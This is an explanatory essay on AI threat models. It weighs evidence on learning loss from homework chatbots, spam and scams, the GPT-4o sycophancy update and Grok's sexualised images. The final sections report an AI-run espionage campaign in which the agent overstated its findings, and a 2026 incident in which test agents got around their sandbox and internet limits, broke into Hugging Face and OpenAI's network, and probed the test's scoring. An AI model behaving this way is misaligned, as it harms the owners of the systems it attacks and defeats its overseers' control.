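These students were not randomly assigned to use AI, and the drop in their monthly exam scores is very large by the standards of education research. In the World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital*, Gabriel Demombynes compares it with a respected trial of AI tutoring in Nigeria, where the gain was less than a quarter as large. He suggests that some children may have started using AI because of a shock that also hurt their schoolwork, such as a parent leaving to work in another province. Strömberg and colleagues answer that only five students who weren't using AI suffered a drop that large within six months. Demombynes accepts that such shocks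 probably played a minor role. The Decoder's *A 26,000-student study shows AI's hidden learning cost* reports losses of about 5 per cent for students who used AI for up to an hour a week and 30 per cent for those who used it for five hours or more. One would expect this pattern if AI was the cause, but it could also arise if students who were already losing interest in school became the heaviest users.

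American data show a similar but smaller effect. Rismanchian and colleagues, several of whom work for the company that owns the maths platform ALEKS, compared the platform's word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot in seconds, with its graph problems, which students answer by dragging points around the screen. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time spent on word problems relative to graph problems fell by 27 per cent among college students and 31 per cent among high school students, but didn't change among ten-year-olds.

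In supervised tests, the odds that a college student answered a word problem correctly fell by 25 per cent relative to graph problems, roughly equivalent to a fall from 67 to 60 per cent of answers correct. The true fall in the odds could be as small as 2 per cent or as large as 44. In unsupervised tests, the odds rose by 85 per cent. A college that looked only at the unsupervised results would have concluded that its students were getting better at word problems and missed the decline in supervised tests. As FutureEd points out, the researchers can't prove that these students used AI, but it is hard to think of anything else that would affect only word problems and only in unsupervised tests.

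Both datasets are better evidence than the small studies behind the popular idea of "cognitive debt". In the best-known of these studies, Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) found that people who wrote essays with ChatGPT had trouble recalling their own arguments and showed weaker brain connectivity while writing. This fits the crutch explanation, but people doing less of the work would be expected to show less brain activity even if they could still write as well without help. To show a lasting loss, researchers have to test people later on something they must do unaided, as the exams did.

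### A better model or a better set-up

The Turkish trial is especially useful to critics of capability-centred threat models because both chatbots ran on GPT-4. The difference in exam results came from the hidden instructions, which teachers had helped write.

Other evidence also suggests that the model's ability matters little once it can do the homework. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a 2026 review, found no significant difference in how much students learned with older and newer versions of ChatGPT. In the Chinese county, the loss from five months of AI use shrank from about 25 per cent in early 2023 to about 16 per cent by June 2025, while the models were improving rapidly. Strömberg and colleagues think students or teachers were gradually adapting.

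Model capability probably affected how many students were exposed. Use in the county accelerated in September 2024 and January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released stronger models. The releases also brought publicity, which may have attracted students too. A harm that shrinks by a third for each user can still grow in total if the number of users rises tenfold, so a threat model would need both figures.

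### Whether it belongs in a threat model

Many people would say that homework is a problem for schools, and that a developer's safety team should spend its time on dangers that schools can't deal with. On this view, teachers know their pupils and can set work that a chatbot can't do for them. *Could ChatGPT get an engineering degree?* (2024) suggested that courses which mainly test memory might return to traditional in-person exams. Schools and universities are already adapting. Sixty-five per cent of British undergraduates say assessment has changed significantly because of AI, according to Durham University's *HEPI survey says AI use is now “near universal” amongst students*, and The 74's *The end of homework?* (2026) reports that some American teachers are giving up homework altogether.

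Supervised exams let schools measure what pupils have learned, but the Chinese results show that they don't ensure pupils learn. Those students knew that a closed-book exam would decide which university they could attend, and most of the AI users among them still seem to have outsourced their homework. Schools also can't control which chatbot a pupil uses at home. Its developer could make it behave more like the tutor version, although a pupil who is tired of hints can switch to a rival. Developers can therefore fix part of the problem, but this is a job for a product team and doesn't make homework a catastrophic risk.

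The stronger case for including it is that these pupils may grow up unable to check AI's work. Bastani and colleagues point out that someone has to check it, because AI makes mistakes that are hard to predict, and that people who never learned a skill may be unable to check work that requires it. They compare this to flying, where American regulators advised pilots to use the autopilot less so that they could still fly when it failed. Many plans for controlling AI depend on a competent person noticing when a system has gone wrong. If ordinary use of AI makes such people scarcer, it weakens a safeguard against much worse dangers, including the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

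Even if a society needs only a few good checkers, and most people never used their algebra anyway, the Chinese data are a little worrying. The top third of students, where future experts are likely to come from, lost more than the bottom third (24 per cent against 16, according to The Decoder). AI systems could check each other and can catch many errors, but two systems with similar training may make the same mistake, and someone still has to judge whether the checking works.

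Evidence from workplaces is thin and mixed. Contractor and Reyes describe a 2026 study by Shen and Tamkin, in which programmers who used AI while learning an unfamiliar set of tools did substantially worse on a later test without it. In another study they cite, practice with an AI drafting assistant improved senior patent lawyers' later unaided work, but not that of junior ones. This would make sense if AI mainly interferes with learning new skills.

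None of these studies measured how well students catch an AI's mistakes, which is the ability the argument is about. Researchers could test this by giving AI-written answers containing planted errors to students who had chatbots do their homework for two years and to students who did their own. If the first group missed many more errors, any threat model that relies on human reviewers would have to account for whether those reviewers had used chatbots to do their homework.

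## Spam, scams and mass-produced content

Someone who uses a chatbot to make money can send thousands of texts a day for strangers to sort through, while a pupil can hand in only a few chatbot essays a week for one teacher to deal with. Each text may do almost no harm by itself, so much of the damage comes from the quantity.

### Why worthless content can pay

Spam is profitable when the reward from a response, multiplied by the share of recipients who respond, is greater than the cost of sending a message. Suppose a spammer makes $20 on each sale, and one in 10,000 people who see his message buys. Each message that arrives then earns him 0.2 cents on average. The table shows the results of sending a million messages in three different ways. All the numbers are invented.

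| Method | Cost | Messages that arrive | Sales | Income | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A person writes each message** | $500,000 | 1,000,000 | 100 | $2,000 | −$498,000 |
| **He copies one message, and filters block 99%** | $100 | 10,000 | 1 | $20 | −$80 |
| **AI writes each message** | $500 | 1,000,000 | 100 | $2,000 | +$1,500 |

The AI messages are no more persuasive than the others. The spammer makes money because AI lets him avoid the expense of writing new messages without sending copies that filters recognise. If each recipient spends ten seconds on the message, he uses up about 2,800 hours of other people's time to make $1,500 in profit.

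Better filters or a smaller reward per sale could make his scheme unprofitable. If filters blocked 80 per cent of the AI messages, he would make 20 sales and take in $400, but lose $100 overall.

AkiraBot, the program that used OpenAI's model to write spam for some 80,000 websites, worked much as the third row describes. According to SentinelLABS's *AkiraBot*, an analysis by researchers at the security company SentinelOne, it gave a small, cheap model a template and some text from each website. The model wrote a message that mentioned what the business did. Because every message was different, filters could not rely on matching fixed wording. The program targeted more than 420,000 websites in total.

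The messages advertised a service that promised to move a business up Google's search results for about $30 a month. The news site 404 Media calls the service a scam. Nobody has published how many owners paid. At the response rate in the invented example, 80,000 messages would bring in eight customers.

### Editors and software maintainers

Some senders don't need to persuade the public, because an organisation has offered to pay for good work and must read whatever arrives. Clarkesworld, an American science fiction magazine, pays authors by the word and used to accept stories all year round. Its editor, Neil Clarke, said in an interview (WDIY, *Sci-Fi magazine stops submissions after flood of AI generated stories*, 2023) that from the start of February 2023 to noon on the 20th, the magazine had received 700 genuine submissions and 500 machine-written ones. He closed submissions that day.

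The chatbot-written stories were worse than almost anything Clarke had seen in 17 years, and there was never a risk that he would publish one. He blamed people online who promise quick money with ChatGPT and share lists of paying magazines. In *A Concerning Trend* (2023), a post preserved in the AI Incident Database, he noted that magazines with higher pay rates and no submission deadlines were suffering most. Clarke had already been getting plagiarised stories for years, and chatbots gave the same kind of person a faster way to submit work they hadn't written. Some of the plagiarists complained after he banned them that they really needed the money.

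Every defence Clarke considered would also have hurt honest writers. Software that claims to detect AI text misses some of it, flags some human writing by mistake, and was too expensive for a small magazine. A submission fee would have shut out too many genuine authors, he wrote in a post quoted in Axios' *Science fiction mag swamped by AI-penned stories* (2023). Accepting work only from known authors would have excluded newcomers, whom short fiction needs. With help from volunteers, he eventually built what he called a rudimentary spam filter, according to Futurism.

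The team that maintains curl, a free program that transfers data in phones, cars and televisions, had a similar problem. From 2019 the project paid rewards to people who reported security flaws. They found 87 real ones and received more than $100,000 in total. Daniel Stenberg, who founded curl, writes in *The pressure* (2026) and earlier blog posts that more than 15 per cent of reports were real in previous years, but fewer than 5 per cent were in 2025. The team therefore had to disprove at least 19 reports for each useful one. A false report can take a long time to disprove because it may describe a convincing flaw in code that works.

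According to LWN, a free software news site, Stenberg asked people to declare whether they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. He banned people, but they could open new accounts the next day. The project stopped paying rewards at the end of January 2026.

The false reports soon stopped, and they didn't return in March when curl went back to its previous reporting platform, this time without rewards. Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) reports that by April the share of real flaws had recovered to about 15 or 16 per cent. The cost model predicts this, since no scheme is profitable if the reward is zero. But AI tools were also improving, and some people who would have sent nonsense in 2025 may have been sending genuine findings a few months later. Rewards also can't be the whole explanation, because similar projects that paid for reports, such as Ruby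 and Rails, had seen no comparable rise in false ones.

A more capable model solved curl's slop problem but left the same few people with even more work. People now send curl about twice as many reports as in 2025. Almost all are written with AI, and most are detailed and worth reading. Stenberg spends nearly all his days on them, and his wife has told him she is worried about his hours.

The same arithmetic applies wherever text is easy to send and slow to read. A job applicant who can produce a cover letter in seconds has little reason to stop at five employers, and an academic who can draft a paper in a day may submit more of them to journals whose reviewers work unpaid. If everybody does this, employers and journals may fall back on personal contacts and famous names, which would be a structural harm even if nobody was spamming or deceiving anyone.

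### Platforms that pay for views

On social media, the platform chooses who sees a post and may also pay the person who posted it. *How Spammers and Scammers Leverage AI-Generated Images on Facebook for Audience Growth* (DiResta and Goldstein, 2024) examines 120 Facebook Pages that had each posted at least 50 AI images. The typical Page had about 71,000 followers. One image of a kitchen got 40 million views in three months, which made it one of the 20 most viewed posts on Facebook. An image of Jesus as a crab, with the caption "Made it with my own hands!", got 209,000 reactions, comments and shares.

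Some of these Pages sold products that didn't exist. Others used the first comment to link to a website full of advertisements, which earned money from each visitor. Facebook helped by recommending posts from Pages that people didn't follow. Such posts grew from 8 per cent of people's feeds in 2021 to 24 per cent in 2023, as Facebook tried to compete with TikTok. Spammers therefore no longer needed to build a following first. DiResta and Goldstein chose Pages that used many AI images, so their study can't show what share of Facebook content these images made up.

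YouTube pays many of its creators a share of advertising income. Kapwing, a video-editing software company, surveyed the 100 most popular channels in each country, according to the Daily Dot. Of these 15,000 channels, 278 published AI slop. They had 63 billion views in total and earned an estimated $117 million a year, an average of about $420,000 each. One Indian channel about a realistic monkey in human situations may have earned $4.25 million, according to Kapwing's *AI Slop Report*. These earnings figures are rough estimates, because Kapwing multiplied views by an average rate and couldn't see whether YouTube was paying a particular channel.

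Whether a video is worth making also depends on what else its maker could earn. The Decoder cites the journalist Max Read, who found that most slop producers live in countries such as India, Kenya and Vietnam, where YouTube might pay more than a typical wage. Payments too small to interest someone in Boston can therefore be worthwhile there.

YouTube has changed or clarified its payment rules several times. In 2025 it extended a ban on earning money from "repetitive" videos to cover "inauthentic" ones, and called this a minor update (NPR, 2025). Kapwing still found a lot of slop on the site that October. By January 2026, 16 of the biggest slop channels had disappeared or lost all their videos. Together they had earned an estimated $9.8 million a year, according to the trade publication Net Influencer. That is about a twelfth of Kapwing's total for all 278 channels. Tubefilter (2026) noted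 at the time that slop was still common on YouTube.

Mass-produced AI content was still circulating in March. DFRLab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* (2026) describes more than two dozen channels where artificial presenters read out war news, some of it invented. In April, campaigners wrote to YouTube about slop aimed at children, arguing that no policy would be enough until the company removed the financial incentive, according to Fortune (2026).

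In July YouTube listed three kinds of video that can stop a channel from getting paid: repetitive low-quality videos, emotionally manipulative ones, and ones in which AI characters discuss sensitive subjects (TechNews, Taiwan, *YouTube 嚴打「內容農場」*, 2026). YouTube said it was only clarifying its existing rules (Southern, *YouTube Explains What Can Stop A Channel Getting Paid*, 2026). On 5 December, Kotzer reported that the company also planned to stop paying for music made with AI (*YouTube Reportedly Planning To Demonetize AI-Generated Music*, 2026).

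YouTube couldn't stop paying everyone, as curl did, without ruining the creators it wants to keep, so it has to tell slop from honest work, and it makes mistakes. *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some people who make their own videos but never show their faces say the crackdown has penalised them too. Without a count of slop before and after each change, it is impossible to tell how well the rules have worked.

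### Counting what machines made

Any such count would depend on how well somebody can recognise AI content. Suppose a detector catches 80 per cent of AI videos but wrongly flags 5 per cent of human ones. If 10 per cent of videos come from AI, the detector will overstate the share at 12.5 per cent, and more than a third of the videos it flags will be human-made. If half of videos come from AI, it will understate the share at 42.5 per cent. Nobody can correct the result without knowing both error rates, and these change whenever a better video model comes out.

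The most widely quoted estimate for YouTube is that AI generated 21 per cent of the short videos it shows to new users. Kapwing opened one new account in October 2025, watched the first 500 videos and judged 104 of them to be AI-generated. A second account might have received quite different recommendations. If Kapwing missed some realistic AI videos, the true figure would be higher. The count covers only recommendations to a new user and predates the removals of 2026, so it doesn't show how much of the site is AI-generated today.

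In April 2026, Stenberg estimated that almost every security report to curl involves AI, based on their phrasing and on detail that he thinks no human would write. He may be wrong about some reports, but it hardly matters, because he can check whether the flaw exists. Clarke could likewise reject a bad story without knowing who wrote it, but he and Stenberg both still had to spend time reading.

### How much fraud involves AI

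Scams involve the same trade-off between effort and return, but the returns are larger. AI reduces the labour of a romance scam, which can bring in thousands of dollars from one victim but requires somebody to flirt with that victim for weeks, often in a foreign language.

In February 2026, OpenAI described a group, probably in Cambodia, that ran a fake dating agency for Indonesian men. It bought social media advertisements aimed at men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. The advertisements led to an AI chatbot that played a flirtatious receptionist, and then to human scammers who used ChatGPT to write and translate their messages. They pressed each man to pay for a series of "missions" before they could introduce him to a woman. They then invented a large final fee, which they called the "kill", and blocked him once he had paid all he could. The group also used ChatGPT to translate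 between Chinese-speaking managers and Indonesian-speaking staff.

Another group posed as lawyers who could recover money people had lost to scams, and imitated the FBI's complaints website. It used ChatGPT mostly for translation.

The first group probably defrauded hundreds of people a month. Judging by its own messages, it appears to have made thousands of dollars a day, though OpenAI couldn't verify this. OpenAI thought a scam's success depended heavily on how it reached people, such as through paid advertising, regardless of how much it used AI. If so, an advertising platform might prevent more of these losses than the model's developer could.

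The best official figures come from the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which covers about a million complaints of internet crime, with total losses of $20.9 billion. It counts AI-related complaints for the first time, listing 22,364 with losses of $893 million.

| Type of crime | All reported losses in 2025 | AI-related losses | AI-related share |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Investment scams** | $8,649 million | $632 million | 7.3% |
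| **Fake business emails** | $3,047 million | $30 million | 1.0% |
| **Fake technical support** | $2,135 million | $19 million | 0.9% |
| **Romance and similar scams** | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
| **All internet crime** | $20,877 million | $893 million | 4.3% |

The true share is probably higher, because the FBI believes that many victims of investment scams don't realise how far AI was involved, and so wouldn't report it. But the $893 million also includes money that some victims would have lost anyway to a scammer who wrote his own messages, and the figures don't show how much.

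Many victims never report their losses. The Consumer Federation of America's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) adjusts for this and estimates losses from AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion. That figure and the $148 billion total are each about seven times the FBI's, so the adjustment provides no new evidence about AI's share of losses.

Losses over time give a rough check on AI's effect. Losses reported to the FBI rose from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $10.3 billion in 2022, before most people had heard of ChatGPT, and then took three more years to double. The FTC, America's consumer protection agency, counts fraud losses separately, and its total grew by a quarter in 2025 to a record of about $16 billion. Even if all the AI-related losses in the FBI's figures were new since 2024, they would explain only about a fifth of the increase since then. AI may have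 kept losses growing when they would otherwise have levelled off, but the totals can be explained without assuming that it did. Cryptocurrency, which makes stolen money hard to recover, was involved in more than half of all losses.

### Politics first, money second

The early threat models were right about the economics. The tailored phishing that Brundage and his co-authors predicted in 2018 is a shift from the first row of the spam table to the third. But most of the worry about machine-written text at scale was about propaganda. When DiResta and Goldstein reviewed research on the misuse of AI in 2024, they found that much of it was theoretical or lab-based, and that it focused on political speech.

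They thought this was a mistake even for people who care mostly about politics, because spammers tend to adopt new technology early and profit until defenders catch up. The Macedonian teenagers who spread false political stories in 2016 wanted the advertising income. The medical spam that OpenAI found among its GPT-3 customers also supports their view.

The early writers gave less attention to where the money would come from. Clarkesworld paid by the word, curl paid per flaw and YouTube pays according to views, and all three offers were open to almost anyone. Someone building a use-centred threat model could have listed such offers and asked what would happen if fluent text and pictures became nearly free. This would have required only one fact about capability, and it would have identified editors and software maintainers as the people who would bear the burden. It would also have raised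 some false alarms, since Ruby and Rails made much the same offer as curl but did not get the same flood of submissions.

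## Harms that changed with the product while the model's abilities stayed the same

When curl stopped paying for reports of security flaws, the false reports soon stopped too, although AI models could still write them. Such changes are a useful test of capability-centred threat models, because if harm rises or falls sharply while a model's abilities stay about the same, those abilities alone could not have predicted the change. The Turkish tutor experiment was a small, controlled test of this kind, with two chatbots built on one model. Larger, unplanned tests occurred with ChatGPT and with xAI's chatbot, Grok.

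### A few days of flattery

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began to release an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version flattered people, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). On the night of 27 April OpenAI changed the model's hidden instructions to reduce the problem. The next day it started to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

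OpenAI traced the flattery to how it trained the update. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals measure things like whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

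In an invented example, someone tells a chatbot that he is about to leave his job to sell novelty umbrellas. The main signal gives a frank answer 8 points and a flattering one 5, while user ratings give the frank answer 5 and the flattering one 9. If user ratings make up a tenth of the total score, the frank answer wins by 7.7 to 5.4. If they make up half, the flattering answer wins by 7 to 6.5, even though the model was able to write both answers in either case.

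OpenAI's standard tests generally looked good before release, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' reactions, a decision it later called wrong. Staff had been discussing sycophancy for some time, yet no test in the release process measured it. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by a malicious user. OpenAI had therefore built the early threat models' focus on attackers into its release process, and that focus leaves out flattery, which can happen without an attacker.

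The episode is also awkward for critics who want developers to pay more attention to use. OpenAI did consider evidence about use, from thumbs-up ratings and a user trial, and both favoured the worse model. People's immediate reactions were a poor guide to their interests. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction instead. That is probably an improvement, but it could still miss harm, because someone who depends on a chatbot may be satisfied with it for months.

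This case is better evidence of a change in behaviour than of a change in harm. OpenAI's account includes no count of people harmed during those few days, and the lawsuits over suicides describe conversations lasting months. OpenAI's account also gives no capability scores to compare the two versions, so the assumption that GPT-4o's abilities barely changed rests on the good test results and the short time between versions.

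### Undressing strangers in public

Much better data exist on the Grok episode. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) recounts that people had been using AI to make sexual images of strangers for eight years by then. In December 2017, Reddit users put the faces of famous women into nude photos. DeepNude, a 2019 app that removed the clothes from people in photos, had more than 95,000 active users. Later apps needed one picture, such as a yearbook photo, and a few minutes. People without an app could ask someone else to make the images. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) studies a board on 4chan where some users request such images and others make them.

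Grok could already do something similar in May 2025. Newcombe reported in *Elon Musk’s Grok AI Is as Gross as You Might Expect* that dozens of X users were replying to women's photos by asking Grok to remove the women's clothes. Grok refused to show the women naked but posted pictures of them in lingerie or bikinis. It began refusing such requests after a press report, according to Digital Camera World's *Remove her clothes*.

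In late December X introduced one-click image editing, which Digital Watch's *Analysis reveals Grok generated 3 million sexualised images* identifies as the start of the surge. On 31 December Musk shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini. Grok's public account posted over 4.4 million images in the nine days that began with Musk's post, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days, according to the *New York Times* investigation *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026).

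They and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, each estimated how many of the images were sexual. The European non-profit AI Forensics had collected an earlier sample, which it describes in *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026).

| Who counted | Images examined | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI Forensics** | 20,000, from 25 December to 1 January | People in minimal clothing | 53%, mostly women |
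| **Center for Countering Digital Hate** | 20,000, from 29 December to 8 January | People in sexual positions, in underwear or swimwear, or covered in suggestive fluids | About 65%, or 3 million images |
| **Conger and colleagues** | 525,000, from 1 to 7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million images |

Six of the eight days AI Forensics sampled came before the surge, and about half of the sampled images showed people in minimal clothing. Unless most of those images came from the last two days, people were asking Grok for much the same things during the surge as before, but about 14 times as often.

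The estimates are for the number of pictures, not the number of victims. The Center for Countering Digital Hate didn't look at the requests, so its total includes pictures of people whom Grok invented, as Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* points out. But 95 per cent of the requests that AI Forensics collected were replies to other people's posts, which suggests that many of the pictures showed real people. The Center also estimated that Grok made 23,000 sexualised images of children. It based this on 101 such images in its sample, so sampling error alone could put the true number anywhere from about 18,000 to 28,000.

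For comparison, one of the largest forums for sexual deepfakes hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. Those videos were probably far more explicit than most of Grok's pictures. But people had to go looking for the forum, whereas Grok posted its pictures beneath a woman's own photo, where her friends and colleagues might see them.

The editing button, Musk's post and the weak safeguards all contributed at about the same time, so we can't tell from the numbers how much each mattered. xAI may also have improved the image model since May, but a sudden improvement on New Year's Eve is a much less likely explanation for the 14-fold increase in undressing.

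### What the restrictions changed

In the second week of January, X limited image generation on Grok's public account to paying users, and the number of images fell significantly. Verified users made 22 per cent of the images before the change and virtually all of them afterwards. AI Forensics complained that X had "monetized the restriction" and left the capability in place. By 13 and 14 January, the share of images showing people in minimal clothing had fallen below 10 per cent. X then announced that nobody could ask the account for pictures of real people in bikinis or similar clothing.

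Grok could still make such pictures, and its separate app and website kept producing images of full nudity and sexual acts. Nine Reuters reporters gave the chatbot photos of themselves and one another in clothes, and often told it that the person in the photo hadn't consented. It produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 requests in mid-January and for 29 of 43 at the end of the month, according to the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*. ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama refused every equivalent request.

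The surge of public images therefore subsided, although the model could still make them. Some of the abuse may have moved to private use, but nobody has published a count of the images people made privately. A privately made image can still harm the person it depicts if its maker sends it to her classmates, but it doesn't automatically appear below her own post.

Regulators have been slower than X. The British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation on 12 January. By 14 October it had narrowed the case to illegal content but had not reached a finding (Ofcom, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026). The European Commission's investigation was also unfinished in early December, when *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) examined X's own risk assessments. European law requires very large platforms to assess the risks their services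 create, but none of the three annual reports X had produced assessed Grok. One classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". According to documents Vergnolle cites, Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

X's reports were supposed to be threat models centred on use, since the law concerns a platform's effects rather than an AI model's test scores. They still did not cover the harm, because X chose which products to include. Centring a threat model on use helps little if the company can leave out its riskiest feature.

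### Subscriptions, advertisements and agents

How a company earns money might also change the harm its chatbot does, but most of the evidence so far is about incentives rather than results. During the surge in Grok images, X's head of product announced that four days of traffic had produced the highest engagement in the company's history. He didn't mention the images. They may have attracted much of that traffic, but it's impossible to tell how much from his announcement.

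In January 2026 OpenAI announced plans to show ads in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT*, it has tested them on the free version and on Go, a cheap subscription, and free users who opt out get fewer messages a day. OpenAI's help page for advertisers, *Ads in ChatGPT*, explains that the system chooses ads partly by the context and intent of the current conversation, and that advertisers can pay by the view or by the click. OpenAI can therefore earn more when people see or click on more ads.

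Suppose each reply costs a company 0.1 cents, and every fifth reply comes with an advertisement that earns it 1 cent. The table compares a casual user with a lonely one over 30 days, both on this free version and on a $20 subscription without advertisements. All the numbers are invented.

| User | Messages a month | Cost of replies | Profit from advertisements | Profit from subscription |
|---|---|---|---|---|
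| **Casual, 10 messages a day** | 300 | $0.30 | $0.30 | $19.70 |
| **Lonely, 100 messages a day** | 3,000 | $3.00 | $3.00 | $17.00 |

If the company sells advertisements, it makes ten times as much from the lonely user as from the casual one. If it sells subscriptions instead, it makes slightly less from the lonely user than from the casual one, so it has no reason to want him to send more messages. But it does want him to renew, and someone who is attached to a chatbot may be reluctant to cancel.

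OpenAI has promised that advertisements won't influence ChatGPT's answers and that it will keep conversations private from advertisers. It also says it doesn't optimise for time spent in the product. Its *Ad policies* list grief, loneliness and serious financial hardship as forms of personal vulnerability, and restrict or bar advertisements in sensitive areas such as dating.

The prediction that OpenAI will weaken these promises is conjecture. Reece (2026), a blogger, quotes the promises and replies that a company that makes money from advertisements will find it hard not to optimise for more of them. Pixel Envy's *Ads in Artificial Intelligence* describes how Google once put its advertisements on a coloured background, which faded to white over the years until only a small label remained. This is a reasonable analogy for OpenAI's advertisement labels, but it is weak evidence about whether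 the answers will change. Outsiders would struggle to find out, because users can see an advertisement below the answer but can't check what influenced the answer itself (*Do ads influence ChatGPT's answers?*).

This kind of pressure can also exist without advertising, because a company that wants to grow can reward a chatbot for pleasing people however the company makes money. The flattering GPT-4o update and the internal memo about raising ChatGPT's daily users both came in 2025, before OpenAI announced any advertisements.

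Personal agents can do more harm in a different way, because they act on a user's behalf. Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* reports that OpenAI's Dots can send email and buy things through the accounts a user connects, and that in December 2026 the company opened them to people who pay $20 a month. Meta's rival agent, Muse, gained more than 10 million accounts in the United States and Canada in its first month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026).

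If a chatbot praises someone's plan to buy a boat he can't afford, he still has to order it himself. An agent with access to his bank card could place the order before he has second thoughts. The same model could run both products, but the same degree of sycophancy would cost him more with the agent. A company that took a commission on purchases would also have a motive to make its agent quick to buy. For now this threat model is plausible but without much evidence behind it, since these agents have been available for only a few months.

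### Trained tendencies and new abilities

Defenders of capability-centred threat models can fairly object that the GPT-4o update did change the model. Sycophancy is a tendency that comes from training, and testers could have measured it before release without observing customers. OpenAI has since added it to its release tests. The episode therefore counts against relying on capability scores, but not against testing models.

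However, testing the model alone would give an incomplete answer. OpenAI's emergency repair that Sunday changed only the instructions, yet it eased much of the problem before the company restored the old model. Testers need to examine the product people will use, with its instructions, memory and filters in place.

Some harms, such as fraud that relies on a cloned voice or a realistic fake video call, also required a new ability. Sexual deepfakes depended on technical progress as well. Ding and colleagues report that the early face-swapping models required considerable expertise and gave uneven results. DeepNude couldn't produce images of men, because its maker had trained it only on pictures of women. If X had let users run the software of 2017 by replying to a post, few would have got a convincing picture.

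Better models greatly increased the number of people who could make these images over eight years, but the product and the publicity around it determined how many people did so over nine days. The number of images differed by a factor of 14 between the nine days before Musk's post and the nine days after it. A forecast based only on Grok's abilities would have given the same number for both periods, so it would have been wrong by a factor of nearly four or more for at least one of them.

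This result applies most directly to harms that many people can cause with little effort. It can't show that abilities matter equally little for attacks that very few people would attempt. Even for those attacks, a company could quickly raise the risk by weakening its filters or opening a restricted model to everyone.

A developer should therefore reassess its product when it adds a reward signal, a button or a new audience, as well as when its model becomes more capable. X would have needed little foresight to do this in December 2025, because its users had shown seven months earlier what they would ask Grok to do.

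## Whether the dangers expected from greater capability have arrived

Developers had to anticipate AI-run cyberattacks and biological weapons from what models could do, unlike the use of Grok to undress strangers in images. By December 2026 AI agents had carried out real break-ins, though with less damage than many people had feared. No publicly known biological attack had depended on AI. Propagandists used AI routinely, but researchers had found little sign that it changed election results.

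### A spying campaign run mostly by AI

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company detected in mid-September 2025. A group that Anthropic believes worked for the Chinese state used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins.

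Claude did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the hands-on work. People chose the targets and approved the most important steps. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, then a person reviewed the results for two to ten minutes. If every ten minutes of human attention kept an agent busy for four hours, one person could in principle supervise 24 agents at once. Brundage and his co-authors had predicted this kind of saving in human labour in 2018.

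The AI was also unreliable. It often overstated its findings, reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as a discovery, so the hackers had to check its results. They relied mostly on existing free security tools. The campaign is therefore good evidence that AI makes attacks faster and cheaper, but not that it made a new kind of attack possible. Anthropic doesn't estimate how many of the break-ins the hackers would have managed without AI, though a state-sponsored group could presumably have managed some.

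The case supports Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about context. The hackers hid their purpose from Claude, and each task looked legitimate on its own. According to Anthropic, the sustained activity eventually led to their detection. Over the next ten days, the company banned the accounts it identified, which is the kind of defence Narayanan and Kapoor prefer.

That defence is weaker when attackers use a free tool. On 4 December 2026 *The New York Times* reported that American officials suspected China-linked hackers of using one called Artex. *China-Linked Hackers Used AI to Breach CIA and FBI Systems, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) lists the affected systems as the FBI's database of criminal records, networks at the Agriculture Department, and an unclassified analysis system that the CIA and other spy agencies use. A Chinese engineer had released Artex that summer to help organisations test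 their own security. If attackers combine such a tool with a model on their own computers, no developer can stop them by banning an account. But it is still unclear how far the hackers got or what they took, and the link to Artex is so far only officials' suspicion.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents attacked a company even though no one had told them to. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It intended the agents to work alone and without internet access, but they got around both restrictions. They then broke into Hugging Face and took control of part of OpenAI's own research network, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

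OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked, not to steal the answers.

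The agents had an unusual reason to cheat. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some tasks turned out to be impossible. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents had quickly worked out how to produce correct answers, but they assumed that the scoring would also check how they had got them. OpenAI's version of the test didn't, so the attack didn't improve their scores.

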